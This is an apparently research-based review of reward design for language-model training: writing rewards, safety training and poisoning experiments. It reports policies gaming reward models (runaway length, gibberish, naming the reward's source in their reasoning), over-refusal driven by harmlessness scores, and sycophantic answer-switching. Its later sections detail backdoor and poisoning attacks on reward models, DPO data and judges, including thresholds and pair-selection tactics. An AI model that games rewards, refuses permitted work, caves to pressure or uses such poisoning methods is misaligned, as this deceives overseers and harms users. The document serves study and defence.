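| Checklist only | 1.2% | 82.8% |
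| Average of the two | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| Scalar model with penalty | 11.6% | 86.7% |

The policy trained on the scalar model alone wrote longer and longer texts, eventually averaging over 1,400 tokens. Training on the checklist alone made the writing worse. The best result came partly from a filter that skips uninformative groups of texts; without it, the win rate was 9.3%. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can fix a scalar model's weakness on instructions without giving up the model.

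### Penalties for habits as they appear

Dynalize, a method developed by Baldo and colleagues, adds penalties during training for habits that a checklist built from the prompt can't catch because no user thought to forbid them. Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, looks for these habits and writes penalties for them. It receives two responses to each of 16 prompts, with their scores and labels showing which ones training is reinforcing, and it needs evidence from at least two prompts before it proposes a penalty.

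A second pass discards any proposal that overlaps with an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A story that scores 12 and triggers three penalties gets 10.5. A penalty leaves the list when no response triggers it, and it can return if the habit reappears. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so policy training doesn't have to wait for it.

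The policy was a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. For stories, it trained on LitBench prompts with the LitBench scalar model as the reward. GLM 5.2 graded 96 stories from each checkpoint on a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100. With the scalar model alone, quality peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by step 200. With penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. In counselling, the penalties raised the peak from 3.69 to 3.92 and the final score from 3.37 to 3.80. In both tasks, the penalised policies declined slightly after their peaks but still finished above the unpenalised policies' peaks.

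The 15 penalties for stories show how the policy exploited the reward model. An early one covers dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles. The next covers garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in an English sentence, similar to the gibberish at Alibaba. Three cover excessive length, because some stories ran past 2,500 words. LitBench had balanced its pairs for length but excluded stories over 2,048 tokens, so the reward model was scoring stories longer than any in its training data. Later penalties cover heroes who start worldwide movements and system logs that interrupt the prose.

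For counselling, there were 20 penalties, including ones for unrequested lectures, asking several questions at once and using too many dashes. When one person said that their irritation "kinda took over", the policy trained on the reward model alone recapped the week at length and offered a list of exercises. The policy trained with the penalties as well briefly asked what that had looked like. On new conversations, over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one of the listed faults. Its replies averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with penalties.

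Exploitation also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that supplied the training votes, rose from 1% to 59%. In counselling, the team let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that repeated phrases would be visible to the reward model. Quality still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

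Baldo and colleagues argue from these results that preference models are worth keeping because they capture judgments that are hard to write down, while penalties can correct faults once they become visible. The experiments support the practical part of this argument, that a scalar model can guide training for longer if something else checks for exploitation. But the team compared the method only with training on the reward model alone, so a good judge or rubric might have done as well without a scalar model.

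The gain in counselling is also better supported than the gain in stories. Late in training, two other judges gave the penalised counselling policy advantages of 0.46 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. For stories, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the results, so its grades may be biased towards a policy trained to avoid what it marks down.

### Revising the whole reward during training

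Penalties leave the main score unchanged, but in *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an AI designer revise everything, including the criteria, the way a judge scores them and the rule that combines the scores. The same criterion can have different effects depending on how it is scored. For example, a judge that rates accuracy on a sliding scale may still give a high total to a text with invented statistics, while a fixed deduction would reliably lower the total.

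Every five training steps, the designer reads recent responses and the scores each part of the reward gave them. It looks for a fault, such as scores too close together to separate good responses from bad ones, and proposes several repairs. The system then rescores the same responses under the current reward and each proposed version. It adopts a proposal only if it fixes the fault and preserves useful differences elsewhere.

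The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on 944 synthetic writing instructions with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Three other models graded the results. The WritingBench score rose from 54.9 to 57.0, compared with 56.5 for the best of four other rubric methods. This lead is small, and gibberish has scored well on the benchmark. The advantage was larger in a separate role-play experiment, where the score rose from 60.9 to 65.7 while all four alternatives ended slightly below the starting point.

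The team also started a new run with the final version of the reward. WritingBench reached only 56.3, and role-play ended at 60.6, no better than before training. The benefit therefore came from changing the reward as the policy changed, and a better fixed rubric at the start would not have produced it. None of the methods compared used a scalar reward model.

### Criteria learned from published authors

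All of these methods depend on somebody judging the kind of text the policy writes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, starts from published work instead, assuming that good authors still write better than current models. Ordinary judges, however, preferred the models' writing. The team removed a section from well-written academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement. The same two models, acting as judges, preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With an ordinary rubric they preferred it every time, because the rubric listed the paper's claims and results and so penalised the original authors for leaving things out.

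The remedy is to adjust the rubrics until the authors' passages score higher than the models'. A language model reads the text before the missing passage and writes a rubric for what should follow. A judge applies the rubric to the author's passage and to a model's attempt. Another model then reviews the cases where the model's attempt scored higher and revises the instructions for writing rubrics. After five rounds, the average gap on held-out academic papers had moved from 4.2 points in the models' favour to 2.8 in the authors' favour. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the new rubrics, and the cycle can repeat with the improved policy's writing.

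For fiction, the team used 2,290 training passages from public-domain books, leaving out any that a model could partly recite from memory. The policy, Qwen3.5-27B, had to continue a scene in the author's style and at about the same length, and a much larger Qwen model applied the rubrics. In tests judged by GPT-5.6, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the authors' own passages score 10. Claude 5 Opus scored 6.8, the highest of the other models.

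These tests used the same story rubrics as training, which favours the trained policy. This advantage can be large. In the experiment on academic papers, after one round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human authors, but its score on a newer set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round brought it back to 10.4.

The stories also developed mannerisms during training. The policy's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, and its semicolon use rose from well below the authors' rate to well above it. The team then added a program that can't judge whether a story is good but can compare such features with the author's passage. This brought the average sentence down to about 20 words and semicolon use almost exactly to the human rate, without lowering the rubric score.

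Rubrics fitted this way might only reward text that doesn't sound like a language model. On the academic rubrics, well-written human papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's writing, and poorly written ones scored 0.37 points higher. The rubrics therefore seem to measure quality, but the fact that even poorly written papers beat GPT-5.6 suggests that the rubrics also measure something about human authorship.

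### What human readers have confirmed

Human readers have tested some of these designs on a small scale. Jia and colleagues collected human comparisons on 166 prompts. The policy trained with the pairwise judge beat the fine-tuned model it started from 47 times and lost 13 times, with 106 ties. Against the policy trained with the scalar model, it won 28 times and lost 18 times, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge's advantage over the scalar model is much clearer in the automatic test than in the human comparisons.

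At Tencent, experts compared texts for 200 prompts. The policy trained with the rule-breaking penalty won 45.5% of comparisons against the one trained on the scalar model alone, and 33.5% against the one trained on a simple average, with ties counted separately. In their abstract, Liao and colleagues give a higher win rate of 72.75% without explaining the difference.

The most lopsided result comes from Meta, where the policy trained on authors' texts beat its starting model 19 to 1 on stories. Li and colleagues judged the stories themselves. They didn't know which model had written which story, but they knew what their method was meant to improve. They complained about the original model's similes, such as air that hung over a table "like a warm cloth". For the evolving penalties, all the evidence of better writing comes from model judges.

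These experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve a model's writing, but not that any of these rewards clearly beats a good scalar model. Two of the designs keep a scalar model and correct its mistakes. Alibaba's pairwise judge replaces the scalar model during policy training, but it learned from preference pairs that a scalar model had selected. The revised rubrics in *EvoRS* rely on the taste that a general Qwen model acquired in its own training.

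Meta's method relies least on preference labels, since it assumes only that the published author's text should win. But it still learns its criteria from examples and needs a capable judge to apply them. When the team tried Qwen3.5-27B as the judge of stories, the model ranked machine-written continuations above the published authors' even with the improved rubrics. An attacker would have no preference labels to flip, but could still tamper with the judge or with the texts used as examples of good writing.

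## Experiments on safety training: harmlessness scores, written rules and judges

Safety training can start from written rules because a developer can decide in advance what its assistant must not help with. It can still go wrong through either harmful compliance, where the assistant gives an answer the rules forbid, or over-refusal, where it turns down a request it should have answered.

Clear violations are easier to judge than borderline requests. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a classifier or an LLM judge can usually tell whether the response explains it. Judging a borderline request requires weighing the possible harm against the help. For example, a worried owner or a thief might ask how car thieves work, and a general overview is fine for both while a detailed guide is not. An assistant that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so a low rate of harmful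 compliance is not very informative without the over-refusal rate.

### Why one score rewards evasive answers

The HH-RLHF dataset, whose prompts Amazon reused for Rufus-Air, shows how a single score can go wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they picked the better response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which training treated as the worse one.

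The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, with better models, added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and its own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense, since the most helpful answer to a bank robber is also the most harmful. A model trained on both kinds could learn when each applied. But many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

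Bai and colleagues explain that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The policy only has to recognise a suspicious request, while a helpful answer takes knowledge and can nearly always be improved. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for refusing the question about car thieves, 2 for a general overview and −4 for a detailed guide. If the policy tries to answer and writes the overview four times in five but the detailed guide otherwise, it scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average. Refusing scores 1, so training favours refusal even though four answers in five would have been better.

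The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers steered conversations towards the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of very good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a policy that could explain what was wrong with a request or talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other teams to have crowdworkers mainly choose the better response.

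Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model use written principles to choose the less harmful response. Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices, so the policy still learned harmlessness from a scalar score. The principles were broad, so what counted as harm depended on how the language model interpreted them.

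### A separate score for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, a Peking University project, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split the score into one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

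The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary scalar reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, a second scalar model whose score rises with harm. Its loss has an extra term that pushes unsafe responses above 0 and safe ones below, so its scores have the natural zero that ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack. The policy then had to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where E[R] is the average reward, E[C] is the average cost and d controls how strict the limit is. In practice, training solves

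min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d),

where θ stands for the policy's weights and λ is the price of harm. While the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the policy is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one.

The limit applies to the average cost, though, so a policy can meet it and still produce a few harmful responses. If d is 0 and four responses have costs of −3, −3, −3 and 5, their average is −1 and the policy passes. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every response but found it too hard to enforce. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later attempts to tighten the limit, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method still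 trades reward against cost, but does so while a frozen model generates text.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful, which would be very unlikely if it refused everything. But the main results don't include an over-refusal rate, and the high initial rate of harmful responses left a lot of room for improvement. Both parts of the reward were learned scalars. The 14 written categories guided the crowdworkers, but the policy never received them directly.

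### Rules added to a helpfulness score

OpenAI tried putting the rules into the reward itself, partly because annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favoured responses that gave suicidal users a US hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. Fixing a habit like that often means collecting new comparisons.

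Their rules sort requests into ones to answer, ones to refuse briefly and ones to decline with sympathy, such as a request for methods of self-harm. They then break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, for example that the response contains a short apology, criticises the user or provides at least part of what the user asked for. A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward becomes

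R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Here R_helpful comes from a scalar reward model trained on ordinary requests. Most of the φ values are the grader's probabilities, with a few that combine them into overall grades such as "ideal", and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the team generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. A prompt to refuse might get a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The loss for each pair was

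max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

which is zero only if the better response leads by at least one point. If a polite refusal scores 3.0 and a preachy one scores 2.5, the loss is 0.5. The weights take a few minutes to fit on a laptop. People labelled just 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

This project includes a rare controlled comparison of learned safety scores with written rules. The team trained policies about the size of GPT-4 with three rewards. Researchers on the team graded the responses without knowing which model had written them. Automatic graders checked the same policies on two public sets of prompts, WildChat for unsafe responses and XSTest for over-refusal. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

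| Reward | Unsafe, human graders | Over-refusal, human graders | Unsafe, WildChat | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Scalar model with human safety comparisons | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The learned safety score produced the safest policy, which also refused most often. Mu and colleagues combine the rates of unsafe responses and over-refusal into one measure, weighted equally, and prefer the rules on that basis. But a harmful answer can be far worse than a needless refusal. If one percentage point of unsafe responses matters more than about 4.5 points of over-refusal, the scalar model is better on the human-graded results.

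The two policies also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the reward wasn't the only difference between them. When the team changed the ratio of prompts the policy should refuse to prompts it should answer, a rule-trained policy made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. The table compares only one setting of each method, so a policy trained with a retuned scalar model might have refused less. Adding the rules to the scalar model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal in smaller policies, so the methods can work together.

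The rules still depended on learned models. When the team dropped the helpfulness score for safety prompts and kept only the rules, over-refusal rose slightly. The rules also needed an accurate grader. Average accuracy on the yes-or-no statements was 44% for the smallest grader they tried and 94% for the largest, and policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests.

### A judge that reads the rules

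OpenAI has also taught its safety rules to the assistant itself. *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes training the company's o-series reasoning models on the text of the rules, so that they can work out which ones apply before they answer.

To make a training example, OpenAI adds the relevant rules to a prompt and has a reasoning model write its thinking and an answer. A judge with access to the same rules discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the policy to reproduce the thinking and the answer, so the policy has to learn what the rules contain. During reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scores the policy's answers. This score replaces a harmlessness score learned from people's choices, although the judge's interpretation of the rules still comes from its own training.

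Other teams can copy the first stage without a reward model. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote rules for eight categories of harm, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and had DeepSeek-R1 generate the reasoning and answers.

### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI's models still reacted to how a request was phrased, even though they had been trained on the rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same electrical details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". o3 had been rewarded in training for deciding correctly whether to refuse, and that decision depended heavily on what the user seemed to want.

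For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded the content of the response instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that seriously breaks the rules gets a safety score of 0 and earns nothing. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering something safer. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal with useful safety advice scores 0.6, and both are perfectly safe, the second earns six times as much. This removes much of the reward for evasive answers.

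It isn't a strict limit, however. A full answer that breaks a rule slightly, with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 1, earns 0.7, while the safe advice earns 0.6. The policy can therefore earn more by giving up a little safety for much more helpfulness, unless the safety score drops steeply for small violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a reasoning model grade the responses. The model trained with the new reward was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, mostly because it offered alternatives instead of only refusing.

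Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules judged 10% of the new model's responses unsafe, compared with 13% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The helpfulness scores suggest less over-refusal, but Yuan and colleagues don't report a separate over-refusal rate.

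On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, the two models were equally safe and the new one was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3 on the same prompts. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is weaker evidence for the method because they differ in much more than their safety reward.

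None of these experiments includes a harmlessness score learned from preferences, so they show that grading the response works better than grading the refusal, whichever kind of model does the grading. Yuan and colleagues call both graders reward models and give each a single output, but don't explain how they trained the helpfulness grader. By August 2026, *ALTSTEER* (2026) was describing a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

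### Safety examples for learned reward models

NVIDIA corrected the gap in HH-RLHF by changing the examples, and kept learned preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the safety data for its generative reward model. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is harmful, often produced with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). For a harmless prompt, the preferred response is a safe answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal. Training on both kinds of pairs keeps the reward model from learning that refusing is always safer.

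NVIDIA generated these responses with five public models, checked them for harmful content with a moderation classifier, and set the preference according to how it had produced each response, so people didn't have to compare them. Much of the safety judgement therefore depends on the classifier. The main benchmark results for Nemotron 3 Nano don't include a safety test, so they don't show how often the policy made either mistake.

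Scalar models can learn to recognise unsafe responses too. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 public safety pairs. The models scored 92.3% and 94.9% on the safety part of RewardBench, and Skywork-Reward-V2 did even better on the harder RewardBench 2. Low accuracy on familiar examples is therefore not a strong argument against using scalar models for safety. But these tests use fixed responses, and Anthropic's trouble with evasive answers appeared only once a policy was training on the score.

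### What the rules leave out

Safety has moved further towards written rules than chat or writing has. OpenAI's methods show the change most clearly, and the Apertus developers wrote a charter for contested topics. But Amazon still relied on the Skywork score to clean up harmful content in Rufus-Air, and NVIDIA's judges combine written principles with learned preferences. Developers no longer need a scalar harmlessness score to catch clear violations, but deciding how to be helpful within the rules still takes some learned judgement, which a scalar reward model supplied in OpenAI's 2024 experiment.

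Rules can partly manage tone, which answers some of the objection that they can't settle tone or cases nobody foresaw. Mu and colleagues had rules against preachy refusals and for acknowledging a suicidal user's feelings. But a grader still has to decide what sounds preachy, and the team's policies were poor at sympathetic refusals until it included more prompts that called for them.

Unforeseen cases are harder to handle. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a critique of OpenAI's method, warns that a model trained this way may learn only to avoid technically breaking rules written in English. The critique accepts the method as one tool, but not as the main strategy for more capable models, and objects to using a model to judge its own outputs.

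In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), Jin, Wu and colleagues suggest teaching models with cases as well as rules, because the right decision often depends on the situation. OpenAI's rules have also become more flexible. Its earlier rules on crime depended on whether a user was asking for advice or instructions, while the newer ones depend on whether the response would make harm materially easier to carry out. The newer standard covers more unanticipated cases, but it leaves much more to the judgment of the model applying it.

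## Poisoning experiments on reward models and on their substitutes

A tampered reward model can damage an assistant only through training. It has to give wrong scores to responses that the policy writes, and the errors have to be large enough to change which of those responses training makes more likely. In experiments, making a reward model give wrong scores has been much easier than changing the policy that learns from it.

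### From a wrong score to a changed policy

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and a sound reward model scores them 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so GRPO gives the responses advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The lowest-scoring response is harmful, and training makes it less likely.

If someone tampers with the reward model so that it adds 2.0 to the harmful response's score, that response scores 1.8. The mean rises to 0.9 and the standard deviation to about 0.59, so the harmful response's advantage becomes about +1.52. The other responses keep their scores, but their advantages fall. The best response's advantage drops from 1.34 to 0.17. The advantage of the response that scored 0.6 drops from 0.45 to −0.51, so training now also steers the policy away from a decent answer.

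A smaller bonus would have been enough, since any bonus above 0.8 lifts the harmful response above the group's mean. A much larger bonus would add little, because it also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In a group of n responses, no advantage can exceed √(n − 1), or about 1.73 for four responses, however high the score.

Bhaskar and colleagues in effect ran this experiment when they added a bonus for the word "absolutely", which soon appeared in nearly every response. But any chat model might use that word, so responses that earned the bonus were likely to come up early in training.

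Training can't reinforce behaviour that the policy never produces. If one response in 20 shows the behaviour, a group of 16 responses has a 56% chance of including at least one example. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 1.6%, so most groups contain nothing for the tampered score to reinforce. An assistant that has already learned to refuse dangerous requests may therefore be hard to corrupt through its reward model alone.

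### What poisoned preferences did to reward models and policies

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, measures both steps. Its dishonest annotator worked on about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and tried to make the reward model score harmful responses above safer ones whenever a secret cue appeared in the prompt. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the safer response scored higher.

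| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 210 poisoned comparisons were enough to push accuracy with the cue below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the cue, accuracy never fell, even when one comparison in ten was poisoned. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was about as vulnerable.

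The policies were harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train Llama 2 policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor took hold only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. At that level, the cue produced harmful answers even on topics absent from the poisoned data, while answers to ordinary prompts stayed safe. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO ran for twice as long, though the effect was weaker. It was also enough for a backdoor limited to one harmful topic.

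Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators. Their 5% figure combines two effects of adding poisoned comparisons. The reward model becomes more confident in its mistakes, and more prompts with the cue enter PPO, because the experiment used the same prompts in both stages. A team that downloads a tampered reward model and trains on its own prompts gets the mistaken scores without the extra prompts, so the 5% threshold doesn't directly measure that team's risk.

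*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that need no cue. The attacker tried to make a model praise or criticise a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees in its everyday answers. The attacker could add comparisons to a public preference dataset but could not control how developers used it. The additions made up 1% of a large dataset drawn from Reddit and 4.6% of the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF.

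The poisoned reward models scored responses with the planted opinion above good ordinary responses in about 80–95% of pairs, while their accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed. The policy, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, then generated 32 responses to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. After three rounds, the attack had worked for 18 of 24 combinations of target, opinion and dataset. For ten of the twelve positive combinations, at least 95% of the policy's answers praised the target, whether or not the prompt was related to it. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and five of them appeared in at most 3% of answers.

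However, Baumgärtner and colleagues had also poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model wasn't the only source of the planted opinion. The attack succeeded in every run where the fine-tuned policy already expressed that opinion in more than 5.3% of its responses. They infer that an attacker who can tamper only with the reward model would probably need a policy that already shows the behaviour about that often. They didn't test this with a clean policy, but their result is the closest evidence here on what would happen if a developer downloaded a poisoned reward model. At a rate of 5.3%, a set of 32 responses has about an 82% chance of including at least one with the planted opinion.

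*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who could only reverse existing preference labels. The attacker wanted to make responses longer, which costs money when a provider charges by the token. When a method called RankPoison reversed 5% of the labels, the policy gave longer answers than an untampered policy on 73% of prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only about one percentage point. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, but reversing labels more randomly raised it to 13.7% and lengthened the answers less.

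In another run, Wang and colleagues raised the share of answers with exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76.3%. Length and punctuation vary in any policy's ordinary responses, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. But the attacker needed access to the whole preference dataset, much more than a single annotator normally has.

### Newer and larger tests

These three projects date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now old and small. Their results are more useful for showing how poisoning works than for estimating how much poisoning a current assistant could withstand. *GREAT*, whose latest version dates from August 2026, uses newer models, but the largest is only Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor in *GREAT* responds to an angry tone in violent requests instead of a fixed phrase, so it can activate on wordings that were not in the poisoned data.

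The Llama policy gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry wording when 1% of the preference data was poisoned, and to 86% when 10% was poisoned. An older attack with a fixed cue reached only 48% and 51% on the same test. These results come from DPO, but the attack also worked through a reward model and PPO.

Several differences make it unreliable to compare the 1% figure with Rando and Tramèr's 5%. *GREAT* targets one kind of request, which Rando and Tramèr found easier than a backdoor for every topic. The Llama policy also gave harmful answers to about 24% of inputs outside the target group, so it was not a very safe assistant to begin with. The main results compare attacks only with one another, so they don't show how often an untampered policy would have answered the same violent requests.

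Size alone doesn't protect a model from poisoned examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes tests on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to use software tools. With 5% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, the models carried out the hidden harmful action 99.6% of the time when the cue appeared. This is much weaker evidence about poisoned rewards, because the models were given examples to imitate and the attacker didn't have to wait for the policy to discover the behaviour during reinforcement learning.

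The same project also trained a poisoned model further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing each one. The model could earn this reward while keeping the backdoor, so later clean training doesn't necessarily undo earlier poisoning.

### DPO

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. This is the best-known result on DPO, and it suggests that removing the scalar reward model makes poisoning easier. If reward models were the weak point, removing them should make it harder.

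The 0.5% attack complicates the comparison because it used carefully selected preference pairs, and the attacker needed a model trained on the clean version of the data to select them. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for a Llama 2 policy's answers when the cue was present, after five passes through the data.

| Share poisoned | Comparisons chosen at random | Comparisons selected with a model's help |
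|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data did about as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. With random selection, DPO therefore needed about as much poisoned data as Rando and Tramèr's PPO policies did. After two training passes instead of five, the selected 0.5% raised the rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for the random 0.5%.

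Choosing which comparisons to poison seems to help an attacker more with DPO than with a reward model. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons with the clearest difference in harm, the attack worked no better against the reward model than poisoning random ones. But an attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train may lose some of the advantage with DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most damaging comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, although Mistral and Gemma shared about a fifth of theirs.

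The DPO policies were also easier to poison with a weaker penalty for drift, which left them freer to follow the bad labels.

*GREAT* offers a fairer comparison because it used the same poisoned data for both DPO and PPO. With 1% of the data poisoned, a small Gemma policy gave harmful answers to 61.7% of the target requests after DPO and 57.3% after PPO. With 10% poisoned, the figures were 76.0% and 69.2%. PPO's separate reward model seems to have given a little protection, but far less than the tenfold difference between 0.5% and 5% would suggest. *PoisonBench* (2024) extends this kind of test to other methods that, like DPO, learn directly from preference pairs, including SimPO and SLiC-HF.

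Switching to DPO could therefore reduce the risk of poisoning for a developer who trusts its own data but would otherwise download somebody else's reward model. It may slightly increase the risk for a developer who uses a public preference dataset.

### Judges and program checks

Trained judges have the same weakness. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write feedback on responses and score them from 1 to 5. They then tampered with its training at three levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker could only add material to web pages that might end up in the training data, and at the highest, the attacker controlled the judge's weights.

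An attacker with full control raised the average score of a chosen model's responses from 1.5 to 4.9, while one with the least access raised it by about 20%. In a test that compared responses in pairs, a judge with 1% of its data poisoned ranked the attacker's model first 76% of the time. A safety filter meant to detect toxic prompts also passed more than 80% of them as harmless when 10% of its training data was poisoned.

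Written criteria didn't prevent poisoning, because tampering with the rubrics in the judge's training examples also worked. Using a general model as a judge without further training gives an attacker fewer opportunities, though the attacker could still poison the model's original training data.

Tong and colleagues measured the judge's scores but didn't train a policy on them. Their attacker also controlled the model under evaluation and could make it always show the cue. In reinforcement learning, a policy would have to produce the cue by itself before a tampered judge could reward it. The same obstacle protects policies from tampered scalar models. The experiment therefore shows that replacing a scalar model with a trained judge doesn't remove the danger of poisoning, but it doesn't show which of the two would do more damage in training.

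Rewards computed by a program don't fully protect against poisoning either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data without changing the program.

### How Olmo 3 learned to give in

Preference data can also change a policy in ways nobody intended. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. The later stage of reinforcement learning barely changed that rate.

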